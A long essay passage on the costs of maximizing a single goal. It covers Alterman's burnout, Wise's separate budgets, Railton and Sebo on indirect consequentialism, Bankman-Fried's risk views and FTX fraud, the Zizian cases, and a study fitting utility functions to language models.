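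His original account does not mention that he was also physically ill. When a reader raised this, he replied under the name tyleralterman that his burnout and depression began about nine months before a gut condition, which made his suffering much worse. His doctors told him that severe stress often precedes symptoms like his. He suspects that maximizing caused stress, which upset his gut, which caused more suffering, perhaps in a loop.

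If he is right that the depression came before the illness, the illness did not start it, but may explain part of its depth and length. That order doesn't show that maximizing caused the depression either. He had also worked extreme hours for years and lost most of the people he could confide in, and either can wear a person down, whatever their philosophy. His philosophy gave him a reason for both, so it may have harmed him mainly through the way it led him to live.

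### Wise's separate budgets

Julia Wise, who used to run Giving What We Can, also once thought that cost-effectiveness should govern everything. In *You have more than one goal, and that's fine*, she recommends keeping goals separate. She wants to improve the world, enjoy time with her children, be a good spouse and stay close to her friends. She sets aside Sunday morning for making pancakes and Monday morning for work. If she donates to a friend's fundraiser for a sick uncle, the money comes from the same budget as coffee with friends, and she doesn't have to justify it as the best way to help the world. She has a separate budget for doing as much good as possible, which she spends strictly by cost-effectiveness.

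In later notes, Wise worries that the essay could push some readers in the wrong direction, because she thinks people should put significant resources into improving the world. She sets her donation budget once a year. She advises people to think now and then about how much others need and let that guide the amount, but not to reconsider it every day, since few people can stay motivated by guilt forever. She suggests giving about 10 per cent of income, which is significant but still allows someone to work for a charity.

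This may look like a refusal to combine goals, but it can also be the result of maximizing a single utility function, the weighted sum of logarithms that leads a donor to give a constant share of her income. Suppose a woman with income M gives away g, spends s on herself, and has the utility function

U = 0.1 ln(g) + 0.9 ln(s), where g + s = M.

Another dollar of giving adds 0.1/g to her utility, and another dollar of personal spending adds 0.9/s. If one were larger, she could gain by moving a dollar to it, so the two are equal at the best split. So s = 9g and, since g and s add up to her income M, g = M/10. She gives 10 per cent of her income whether she earns $20,000 or $200,000. On an income of $50,000, giving $5,000 yields a utility of 10.495, compared with 10.474 for giving half as much and 10.458 for giving twice as much.

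The same function explains why she can ignore cost-effectiveness outside her donation budget. Suppose she cares about the good her gifts do, and the best charity does e units of good per dollar. The first term becomes 0.1 ln(e × g), which equals 0.1 ln(e) + 0.1 ln(g). Choosing the best charity raises the first part but has no effect on how much she should give. If someone discovers a charity ten times as effective, she switches to it and still gives 10 per cent, whereas the teacher with fixed weights had to leave home as soon as the clinic bought better equipment.

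Alterman's comparison with eating and sleeping also fits. As either budget approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no amount of spending on one goal can make up for abandoning the other.

Any behaviour fits some utility function, so the formula doesn't show that Wise has this one. Her response to an unexpected expense would be better evidence. Suppose the woman earns $50,000, sets aside $5,000 for charity, and then has to pay $9,000 for a roof repair that leaves her no better off than before the leak. She now has $41,000 to divide, so under the formula she should cut her giving to $4,100. If she still gives $5,000, she is following a rule or keeping a promise. She might have a good reason to do so, since constantly reopening the question has drawbacks that the formula doesn't include.

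### A reader who wants only one final goal

One commenter on *You have more than one goal, and that's fine* argues that Wise confuses the question of whether to calculate cost-effectiveness with the question of which final goals to have. In the commenter's view, people can use cost-effectiveness for personal goals such as fitness, and can pursue the good of the world without calculating. The commenter thinks no one should have final goals besides the good of the world. They consider utilitarianism the best supported theory if there are objective moral truths. If there aren't, they still have no reason to care more about Wise's family than about anyone else's, and so can't endorse her attitude. They accept activities that really are essential to a healthy personal life, but not gifts to a local arts organisation.

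The second half of this argument is weak. Wise can care about her children without needing strangers to care specially about them. But the commenter makes a good point about evidence. The people who write about handling moral anxiety are the ones who feel it, and others then repeat their warnings without having had the experience. The commenter's own practice is to skip a mocha when buying one seems wrong, and an occasional lapse causes no distress.

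Another reader sees a practical problem with separate budgets. A goal such as preventing suffering has no natural stopping point, so this reader would always have to justify giving any resources to friendship or rest instead. The reader settled the conflict by treating every other goal as self-compassion, a part of compassion for everyone, and reports that this works. The budget formula suggests another solution, which is to have the returns on such a goal diminish fast enough that it doesn't take over. The formula's value for giving rises without limit, but giving never gets more than a tenth of income because each further dollar adds less.

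### Greenberg on misdescribed values

Spencer Greenberg thinks people who claim to have only one final goal are usually wrong about themselves. He advises people to find out what they value for its own sake and to pursue all of it, a life philosophy he calls Valuism. Greenberg and Ace apply this to effective altruists who say only happiness and suffering matter. They doubt that any human brain works that way, partly because evolution would have eliminated a creature that cared about every stranger as much as about itself.

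As tests, they ask whether you would let someone you love suffer terribly for a 1 per cent chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering. The trade spares 1.01 people in expectation for the one it harms, so a strict utilitarian has to accept it. They also ask whether you would prefer a world of tiny, mindless robots in constant pleasure to a slightly less happy world of intelligent beings pursuing their own projects. Anyone who hesitates seems to value something besides total happiness.

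Greenberg and Ace say that people who deny their other values tend to burn out, and cite Alterman as an example. They also argue that denying those values makes little sense for someone who rejects objective moral truth, because she then has no reason outside her own values to ignore most of them. They expect effective altruists who accepted all their values would be happier and would still put much of their time and energy into helping the world.

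One critic replied that preferences can be irrational, and that if a woman prefers counting blades of grass to a film she would enjoy, her friends should try to change her mind. Another pointed out that even without objective moral truth, a person can examine her spontaneous feelings, reconcile them, and act only on those she endorses. That reply is ambiguous, because a person who recoils from letting her sister suffer for strangers learns what she feels now but may still wish she felt otherwise. Alterman had wished that for years, but his other desires did not go away.

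Valuism is compatible with having a utility function. Greenberg and Ace object that people who suppress their other values produce less total value by their own standards, which assumes that a person's values can in some sense be added up. Their advice amounts to including the right goals in that sum.

### Who writes these accounts

People who ruin their health for a cause have more to write about than people who quietly give a tenth of their income for thirty years, but those who never recover may not write at all. The published accounts therefore favour people who suffered and then found an answer. Alterman was also writing for a contest that invited criticism of effective altruism. Several readers recognized their own experience in his, but readers who did not had less reason to comment. The 2022 survey of members gave a less gloomy picture.

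Some people also report living with a single overriding goal and feeling fine. One is the reader who treats every other goal as self-compassion. Someone who replied to that comment said that self-compassion allowed a maximizing outlook without spiralling guilt. These reports are a few forum sentences by people still committed to the project, so they deserve no more trust than Alterman's account. But they are enough to show that such an attempt does not have to lead to a collapse like his.

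Memory is a further problem. Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, calls Mill's book notoriously guarded. Mill drafted it in 1853 and 1854, more than 25 years after the crisis, and then cut passages that conveyed the emotion in his relationship with his father. His account of the crisis is therefore shaped by the theory of feeling he later based on it. Alterman likewise attributes his depression to a philosophical mistake that he identified only afterwards. Both men's accounts are more reliable about what they did and felt than about the causes.

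### Whether burnout counts against coherence

The simplest explanation of Alterman's collapse is a bad forecast. Suppose someone works thirteen hours a day, seven days a week, for two years and then can't work for three. She puts in about 9,500 hours. Someone who works an ordinary forty hours a week, with four weeks off a year, puts in 9,600 over the same five years. A person who cared only about her output and foresaw the burnout would choose the ordinary job.

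But Alterman tried to correct this mistake. In his second phase he allowed himself friends, films and poetry because he thought they would help him work, and he got worse. This fits Greenberg's explanation better, because Alterman still wanted love and art for themselves but allowed them only as aids to his work.

Neither explanation is evidence against coherence. The four axioms allow a person to value dancing for its own sake, and they don't require her to work any particular number of hours. If Alterman's stated utility function left out most of what he wanted, its failure is evidence only against that function. An account would count against coherence only if a person included all her goals and still couldn't keep to any rates of exchange between them, or was harmed by keeping to them.

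One remark by tyleralterman comes closer to this. He writes that his new balance often "goes out the window" when he meets someone in extreme distress, such as a dazed and injured woman he saw on the Berlin subway. He already knew that millions of people suffer as badly out of sight, so seeing her taught him little about the world. If seeing one such person changes how much of his own life he would give up to help, his rates depend on what is in front of him. This could be a fault he would correct on reflection, or he may have no settled rate. He says only that he needs to think about it more.

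### Caring about things for their own sake

Philosophers had described something like Alterman's second phase long before he lived through it. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) imagines a devoted husband, John, who explains that people should help those they are well placed to help, and that he knows his wife's needs better than anyone. She might reasonably feel hurt, because she hardly appears in his reasons. Juan, another devoted husband, says that he does things for his wife because he loves her. He adds that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, but only after a friend presses him about needier people.

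Juan acts directly from love, but he would live differently if he came to think his life morally indefensible. Railton calls someone like this a sophisticated consequentialist. Such a person is committed to living in whatever way does the most good, and for that reason doesn't always try to calculate what would do the most good. Railton compares this person to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. On a coach's advice, the player learns to love tennis for itself, and he wins more. He would drop the new attitude if it stopped helping him win, but he doesn't think about this during a match.

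By this standard, Alterman did the second phase badly, because he kept checking whether each pleasure was making him productive. A defender of maximization could say that he should have let himself become absorbed. Alterman now reports that he does better work when he does it for its own sake. One of his readers thought this sounded like a trick, because someone who lets go only on the promise of doing more good hasn't really let go, which requires accepting that they might do less.

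In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) raise the related objection that the conditions under which someone would end a relationship help to determine what kind of relationship it is. If Juan would leave his wife whenever leaving did more good, the objection may apply even if he never thinks about it. Railton answers that nearly all commitments have conditions. A parent can love two children for their own sakes even though, in a conflict, at most one of those commitments can come first. That seems right, but a friend may care what the conditions are. Most people would accept that a friendship could end over a betrayal, but fewer would accept that it could end because a stranger needed the time more.

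The textbook chapter *The Alienation Objection* offers utilitarians another defence, from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. On his view, total welfare matters only because each person does, so a utilitarian can visit a sick friend for the friend's sake. This defence doesn't extend to hobbies such as Alterman's dancing. The chapter concedes that hobbies are probably valuable only for the happiness and company they bring, and that dwelling on this could spoil them.

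Railton thinks that reducing every goal to happiness is a form of alienation. He prefers to treat several goods as valuable in themselves, including happiness, knowledge, beauty and solidarity, and to give each a weight. In his view, the right act is the one that adds most to the weighted sum in the long run. A person who accepted this would measure everything on one scale while still believing that several things matter.

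### A goal that advises against itself

If trying to do the most good leads people to do less of it, a person who wants to do the most good has a reason to stop trying. The philosopher Derek Parfit, quoted in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal* (Adams 1989), calls a theory indirectly self-defeating when someone who tries to achieve the aims it gives her achieves them less well. Parfit held that this does not refute a moral theory. Railton makes the same point by imagining an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity unless people follow Kant's ethics. By their own theory, consequentialists should then become Kantians. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) disputes this defence, arguing that consequentialists cannot simply borrow the decision procedures of people who reject their theory.

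In *Esoteric Altruism*, Sebo (2023) asks whether effective altruism has this problem. He notes that a moral theory can be true even if nobody should believe it, but he interprets effective altruism as a practical project, which people take up in order to carry out. If aiming to do the most good always backfired, utilitarianism could still be true even though everyone should forget it, but effective altruists would have nothing left to do.

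Sebo considers three ways this might happen. The aim might be useful so rarely that organizing a movement around it would be like calling an astronomy club a string theory club. It might be safe only for a careful few, who would have to hide it from everyone else. Or nobody might be able to handle it, so effective altruists would have to persuade even themselves to give it up. He thinks each is true to a moderate degree, and he finds this acceptable because many projects pursue their aims indirectly. He also doubts that people could weigh harms and benefits reliably enough to learn that they should never weigh them, but not reliably enough to use the method for anything else. He leaves open whether the problem is worse than he expects, because he lacks the evidence to tell.

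A person who resolves to maximize, like Sebo's project, has to put that resolution into practice. Mill kept happiness as his standard but stopped aiming at it directly. Sebo expects effective altruists to do something similar with their careers and families, treating them mainly as ends in daily life even if they still regard them mainly as means in theory. He considers this tension common and appropriate. Alterman could not live with that tension, and he changed the theory.

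## Two public failures: FTX and the Zizians

Alterman's attempt to do the most good mainly hurt Alterman himself, but two other stories from the same circles ended in serious harm to other people. Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he was getting rich to give the money away, took billions of dollars from customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Prosecutors have tied members of the Zizians, a small group that split from the rationalist community, to a series of violent deaths. Critics often present both stories as warnings against following abstract arguments wherever they lead. The critics may be right, but in each case it is hard to tell which idea, if any, caused the harm.

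### What Bankman-Fried said about risk

Bankman-Fried started a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019. He was worth about $20 billion on paper by April 2022, when 80,000 Hours published a long interview with him. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* sets out Bankman-Fried's argument for taking large risks. He argued that people who spend money on themselves soon run out of things they want, so they should be careful about risking it, but that the world's problems are far larger than any fortune. He said that fighting one tropical disease takes about a billion dollars a year, and guessed that donors could spend at least $100 billion before good uses ran short. He concluded that a donor's second billion does as much good as the first, so donors should be close to risk-neutral and try for enormous successes.

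His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, largely agreed, saying it would be madness for a private person to stake $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion, but "not so crazy" for an altruist. In its summary of the episode, 80,000 Hours told readers to choose a 10 per cent chance of donating $15 billion over donating $1 billion for certain, and called the approach totally rational.

He gave the same advice in a talk to students in Stanford's effective altruism group. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* quotes him as saying that anyone who puts their chance of success above 30 per cent is almost certainly not being ambitious enough. He thought people earning to give should probably choose a path on which the median amount they donate is zero or close to it, and he saw no special virtue in having at least some impact. Most effective altruists are more cautious, judging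 by the 2024 survey, in which the average respondent neither agreed nor disagreed with risk neutrality.

Bankman-Fried's favourite example was FTX itself. He said he had given it a 20 per cent chance of succeeding at all, and that nobody else at Alameda was as optimistic. The biggest exchanges made a few billion dollars a year, so a 20 per cent chance of matching them was worth around $400 million a year. He discounted this heavily because FTX could succeed without becoming the biggest, but he still thought it was well worth trying. As Constantin points out, almost any entrepreneur would take that bet. Far fewer than one start-up in a thousand grows so large, and the founder of a failed one can usually find another job. The example shows that he was ambitious, but it doesn't distinguish risk neutrality from ordinary business sense.

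### Betting the Earth

In another 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen gave Bankman-Fried a clearer test. He offered him a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. He was willing to play as long as the two Earths could not affect each other, since otherwise people from one might have settled the other anyway. When Cowen asked whether repeated play wouldn't end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence". Cowen reprints the exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*.

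Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After n rounds the expected number is 1.02ⁿ, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds | Earths if every toss comes up heads | Chance that anything survives | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1 in 706,000 | 1.49 |
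| 100 | About 1 followed by 30 zeros | 1 in 175 billion billion billion | 7.24 |

After ten rounds, he would have traded the existing Earth for a 1-in-840 chance of 1,024 Earths. The expected number of Earths would be only 22 per cent higher, and all of that number comes from the case in which every toss came up heads.

The game is a problem even for someone who accepts these numbers. One more round always raises the expected number of Earths by 2 per cent, so a risk-neutral player should never stop. But a player who never stops will lose everything with probability 1. Stopping after a million rounds is better in expectation than stopping after a thousand, and never stopping is the worst plan. So maximizing the expected number of Earths in each round can't give the player a best plan for the whole game.

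The axioms don't require anyone to play. A person whose utility has an upper limit will refuse at some point. Someone who values a second Earth even 4 per cent less than the first will refuse the opening round, because 0.51 × 1.96 is slightly less than 1.

### People who think he was right

Some people still defend his answer. One argument on LessWrong is that nobody can imagine what doubling the value of the world would mean. A second Earth might come nowhere near it. The prize would have to be something like the end of ageing and of nearly all suffering, and many people might risk a great deal for that. By the fifth or tenth round, nobody could picture the prize, so horror at the bet is a poor guide to whether to take it.

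This defends a different bet from the one Cowen offered. If "double" means twice as good by the player's own values, an expected-utility maximizer accepts a 51 per cent chance of it by definition. Cowen offered a second Earth, so Bankman-Fried had to decide how much that was worth. By accepting, he committed himself to the view that a duplicate Earth adds as much value as the original, and that a thousandth Earth would add just as much.

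Another defence uses a case where risk neutrality seems plainly right. All 1,024 people in a village have a fatal parasite, and one gold coin buys the cure for one villager, chosen at random. A visitor with a single coin can stake all her money on a 51 per cent chance of doubling it, as often as she likes. If she buys one cure, each villager has a 1-in-1,024 chance of living. If she plays until she can cure everyone or has lost everything, each villager's chance rises to 1 in 840, so every villager should want her to play.

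The example works because each cure is worth as much as the last and she has to stake everything each time. If she could bet a hundredth of a coin at a time and had no deadline, she would have about a 98 per cent chance of winning enough to cure the whole village, although this would take about five million tosses. Staking everything is best only when smaller bets are unavailable or time is short.

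The villagers would also all agree to their gamble, whereas almost everyone on Earth would object to being put at risk by Cowen's. A person can think that ten rounds have the higher expected value and still think that nobody has the right to play them on everyone else's behalf. Changing the odds would not answer this objection, because it is about how a person may act.

### The Kelly stake

A gambler who is free to choose her stake can use a formula that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. Suppose she bets a fraction f of her money on each toss of a 51 per cent coin. A win multiplies her money by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over many tosses she wins about 51 per cent of the time, so the logarithm of her money grows on average, per toss, by

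g(f) = 0.51 × ln(1 + f) + 0.49 × ln(1 − f).

This is greatest when 0.51 ÷ (1 + f) = 0.49 ÷ (1 − f), which gives f = 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so she should stake 2 per cent of what she has. The table shows what happens to $100 over 1,000 tosses.

| Stake on each toss | Median result | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Kelly) | $122 | $149 |
| 4% | $100 | $222 |
| 10% | $5 | $737 |
| Everything | $0 | About $40 billion |

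The expected result rises with the stake, but the median result falls once the stake exceeds 2 per cent. At 10 per cent, a typical gambler loses nearly all her money, even though the bet is in her favour.

Bankman-Fried knew Kelly's formula and rejected it. In a 2020 Twitter thread, he described someone with $100,000 who is offered a single bet with a 10 per cent chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake would be about $10,000, but he said he would bet more like $50,000 because his utility was closer to linear in money than logarithmic. At those odds, even five times the Kelly stake would make money in the long run. For a 51 per cent coin, five times the Kelly stake is the 10 per cent stake in the table.

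Constantin argues that Bankman-Fried misunderstood the Kelly formula. He treated it as advice for people whose happiness depends on the logarithm of their wealth, but it follows from repeated betting alone. Because winnings multiply, a person who maximizes the average logarithm of their wealth will almost certainly end up richer over a long series of bets than anyone who bets differently. On this view, a donor who wants the most money in the long run should also use the formula.

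That is correct for a donor who cares about what will almost certainly happen. It doesn't refute someone who cares about the average over all possible outcomes, including the extremely lucky ones, and Constantin acknowledges that staking everything gives the highest average. Bankman-Fried's reply to Cowen suggests that he understood and accepted this. If so, he made no mathematical error on this point, but he ranked gambles by a standard that most people would reject once they saw the table.

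### How fast the returns diminish

His factual claim was weaker. He argued that money given to the world's problems has negligible diminishing returns because those problems cost far more than any donor has. This doesn't follow. As Constantin observes, $2,000 may buy twice as many mosquito nets as $1,000, but a donor with billions cannot keep buying more of the same thing. The best projects get funded early, new organisations struggle to absorb large sums, and a donor's judgement gets worse as she has more to give away. FTX's charitable fund backed many small new organisations, where returns fall fastest.

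Even slightly diminishing returns can change whether a donor should take a gamble. Suppose the good done by a donation of x dollars is proportional to xᵃ, where a = 1 means no diminishing returns. The 10 per cent chance of $15 billion beats a sure $1 billion only if 0.1 × 15ᵃ is more than 1, so a must be above 0.85. This means that doubling the money must do at least 80 per cent more good. For a double-or-nothing bet with a 51 per cent chance of winning, doubling the money must do at least 96 per cent more good. If returns are anything like the logarithmic ones Todd guessed at for a whole cause, a large donor should refuse both gambles.

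A small donor who gives $5,000 a year to a cause that receives billions barely affects how much remains to be done, so she can be almost risk-neutral with that money. But Bankman-Fried was expected to become one of the two largest funders in effective altruism, and many charities had planned around his money, so his argument suited him much less than it would have when he was poor.

### The fraud

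FTX promised customers that it would keep their deposits safe and use them only for their own transactions. Instead, Bankman-Fried moved the money to Alameda, which spent it on risky investments, political donations and property in the Bahamas. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A year later, a jury in New York convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy.

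The main witness against him was Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, had at times been his girlfriend, and had pleaded guilty. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism didn't work. She said the only rule that mattered to him was to do whatever would maximize utility. She also said he had told her he would flip a coin that would destroy the world if he lost, as long as the world would be more than twice as good if he won.

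Ellison testified that when Alameda's lenders asked for their money back in June 2022, Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' deposits. She then drew up several versions of a balance sheet for a lender, and he chose one that hid the borrowing. She told the jury that when she joined Alameda, she would not have believed she would later send false accounts to lenders or take customers' money, but that she had grown more comfortable with it over time. She was not a neutral witness, because she hoped for a lighter sentence, but other former colleagues and the company's records supported much of what she said.

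In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. Kaplan took up Ellison's testimony about the coin and, according to a courtroom report that Cowen quotes, described Bankman-Fried as someone who would stake all life on the planet on a coin toss. He also said that Bankman-Fried had known his conduct was criminal and regretted only having made a bad bet about getting caught. When the defence argued that customers would recover their money in the bankruptcy, Kaplan answered that a thief who gambles his loot in Las Vegas and wins does not earn a shorter sentence by returning what he stole.

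Bankman-Fried's appeal relied on the same argument. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), he complained that the trial judge had stopped him from showing that his investments were sound and that investors would be repaid in time. In June 2026, a three-judge appeals panel ruled that this made no difference because he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money".

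The court also upheld an order that he forfeit $11 billion. It called the evidence of his role "robust", according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). The trial judge had already refused him a new trial. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction. He asked whether juries in such cases should hear evidence about victims' losses and whether the Constitution allows so large a forfeiture, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

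### Why he did it

There is fairly good evidence that Bankman-Fried meant what he said about risk. He made the same argument on Twitter in 2020, to students and in two podcasts. If Ellison is right, he also made it in private, where he had no public to impress. Ellison had endorsed double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage on her blog. Alameda's conduct was consistent with these views. Ellison testified that in 2021 she warned him that further investments could leave the firm unable to repay its lenders in a downturn without using customers' money, and that he went ahead.

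A few days after FTX collapsed, the journalist Kelsey Piper of Vox asked Sam Bankman-Fried in private messages whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that this wasn't all of it. He also took back his earlier advice that people should not do unethical things for the greater good. He later said he had not expected her to publish the messages. They don't show whether he was a cynic who never cared about the greater good or a sincere utilitarian who had never believed in ethical rules, since either might have said the same things.

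It is also possible that philosophy had little to do with what happened at FTX. People who handle other people's money have always been tempted to borrow it, expecting to put it back, and few of them have been utilitarians. Some of the missing money paid for comfortable living. Bankman-Fried's reputation as a philanthropist made customers and investors trust him, which gave him a reason to keep talking about doing good whether or not he believed what he said.

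Risk neutrality alone would not have led Bankman-Fried to steal. A risk-neutral trader who refuses to touch her customers' deposits can ruin herself and the investors who chose to back her, but her customers get their money back. Someone with no rule against theft could see taking $1 million from customers and giving it to very poor people as an excellent trade, even with no gamble involved, because a dollar does far more good for a very poor person than for a typical customer. His lack of a rule against theft explains the crime better than his attitude to risk does, though that attitude helps explain why the losses were so large.

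A careful utilitarian would point out that this calculation leaves out most of the consequences, such as prison, ruined charities and the loss of trust in everyone who shares the thief's views. Karnofsky had warned two months before the collapse that some people would do the calculation badly. The person who most wants the money is a poor judge of the chance of getting caught.

Effective altruism's share of the blame is harder to judge. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* argues that the movement's leaders encouraged Bankman-Fried's risk-taking, but that the movement gives people less incentive to be dishonest than most groups do. The paper points to an 80,000 Hours article on ambition that told readers to limit their downsides and make a backup plan. The advice concerned readers' own rent, health and careers, and didn't mention customers, employees or charities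 that might come to depend on them.

### What the Zizians believed

Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate from Alaska, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join the rationalists and effective altruists. She came to think that their institutions had betrayed their principles, partly by ignoring animal suffering. Staff at the Center for Applied Rationality grew worried about her and stopped inviting her to events. In 2019, police arrested her and three others at a protest against the Center. Her associates, whom outsiders call Zizians, don't use that name and deny having a leader or even being a group.

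The Zizians combined strict veganism and anarchism with theories of their own. One was that the brain's two hemispheres can be separate people with different genders and conflicting values, one perhaps good and the other evil. This is close to the reverse of goal aggregation, since it assigns a person's conflicting goals to two agents instead of combining them into one consistent set of preferences.

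The Zizians also drew on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Under this theory, a person should choose as though she were deciding the result of her reasoning everywhere it occurs, including in the minds of people who predict her. In Newcomb's problem, this means taking one box. It also suggests that she should be someone who never gives in to blackmail, because blackmailers who can tell this have no reason to threaten her. The Zizians took this to require unyielding resistance to whatever they saw as coercion or wrongdoing.

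How well the policy works depends on how accurately blackmailers predict who will refuse. Suppose a person loses 10 by giving in to a threat and 100 if it is carried out. Someone who always gives in loses 10 each time. Someone who never gives in loses an average of 1 per blackmailer if they misjudge her one time in 100, and 20 if they misjudge her one time in five. Refusing is better than giving in only if they predict her correctly more than nine times in ten.

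The policy is useless against people who aren't making predictions. A landlord who sues for unpaid rent, or an officer who stops a car, does so whoever the other person is. Resisting them to the end loses 100 every time and deters nobody. People applying the theory have to decide for themselves whether a demand for rent is blackmail, and angry or frightened people may see threats everywhere.

### Six deaths and the cases in court

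The table lists the deaths, with the position in court as of late 2026. The charges are allegations.

| Date | Who died | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, an associate of LaSota. Her landlord, Curtis Lind, shot her and said that a group had stabbed him | Prosecutors charged two others with her murder, on the theory that their attack led Lind to shoot; trial due in January 2027 |
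| December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko, shot at home in Pennsylvania | Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle in June 2026; she has denied killing them |
| 17 January 2025 | Curtis Lind, stabbed in Vallejo, California | Prosecutors charged a data scientist aged 22 |
| 20 January 2025 | David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, in a shootout in Vermont | Prosecutors charged Teresa Youngblut, who pleaded not guilty, and are seeking the death penalty |

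So far, courts have mainly decided who stays in custody, and no jury has convicted anyone of any of the killings. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported that seven members were in jail awaiting trial in three states that February. One of them, Daniel Blank, later left jail on $15,000 bail on condition that he live alone and wear a GPS tracker, according to the Star Tribune (2026). LaSota and Michelle Zajko stayed in custody.

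*Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (Keays, 2026) reports the case against Zajko. The prosecutor, Tanner Rouse, said he was certain that she had been in the house and had arranged her parents' deaths, but not certain that she had fired the gun. He believed others took part but did not know who they were. Zajko had written to the media in 2025 that she did not murder her parents.

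In Vermont, Youngblut's lawyer asked the court in July to ensure that evidence was preserved and shared. He said he had received little of it in 18 months, and he feared that recordings on officers' private phones might disappear (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). LaSota will represent herself in a federal gun prosecution in Maryland (Fenton, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, 2026).

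Nobody can say with confidence what part the group's ideas played until these trials are over. Prosecutors say Lind's killer wanted to stop him from testifying about the 2022 attack. If so, the killing had an ordinary criminal motive, though the group's beliefs may have made it easier to treat a landlord as an enemy in the first place.

### Brennan on harmful groups

In a 2025 essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, looked for what the Zizians had in common with other troubled groups. These included Leverage Research, whose members spent long hours probing one another's psychology. Brennan argued that Yudkowsky's early essays seemed to promise that people could learn to think much better and help decide humanity's fate, and that newcomers who found no such training were vulnerable to anyone who claimed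 to offer it.

Brennan also blames habits that rationalists usually admire. Rationalists act on an argument's conclusion even when it is strange, whereas most people would ignore the argument. The danger grows when a group believes the stakes are enormous, when its members live and work together with few outside friends, and when they study their own minds instead of doing work that can visibly fail. On this account, the theory matters less than whether anyone can tell its believers that they are wrong.

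Brennan's explanation fits parts of both stories. LaSota's associates lived together on boats and then in trucks, and some cut off old friends. Bankman-Fried's inner circle shared a home in the Bahamas. But FTX did work that could visibly fail, and that did not save it. The explanation also relies mostly on groups that went wrong, though Brennan's essay mentions others with equally strange beliefs that seem to have done no harm.

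### The people who did no harm

To find out whether risk neutrality makes people more likely to commit fraud, we would need to know how many risk-neutral people never did, and how often similar people without the belief commit fraud. One major fraudster among 20 people who shared Bankman-Fried's views would suggest that the views are very dangerous, but one among 5,000 might be no more than we would expect among people who work in finance. His colleagues who pleaded guilty don't count as separate cases, because they worked for him.

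The 2012 LessWrong survey provides a rough comparison group for the Zizians. Most respondents favoured taking one box in Newcomb's problem, as timeless decision theory recommends, and very few of them can have gone on to hurt anyone. Believing the theory is therefore not enough to make a person violent. But most of them never applied it to a real dispute, such as one with a landlord, so we can learn little from the survey about the few people who organize their lives around the theory.

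Bankman-Fried's case is enough to show that someone can be clever enough to reason about expected value and still not see why he should keep ordinary rules. He had heard the arguments about Kelly betting, diminishing returns and the value of honesty, and he could discuss them fluently, but they did not make him cautious or honest. We can't tell from two notorious cases how often this happens, because nobody would have written about them if they had turned out well.

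## How far the human record carries over to AI agents

The people described so far have all had bodies, friends and a limited capacity for arithmetic. AI agents may differ in all three respects, so it matters how much of the human record depends on these traits. Researchers can also measure AI models' preferences directly.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues studied 23 language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times and in both orders, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

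They then assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies at random around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). On this assumption, the chance that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the kayak 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted percentages fit the model's answers as well as possible. Mazeika and colleagues then checked the result against comparisons they had held back.

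The fit improved steadily with model size. Larger models were more decisive and had fewer circular preferences. If a model answered at random, its preferences would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

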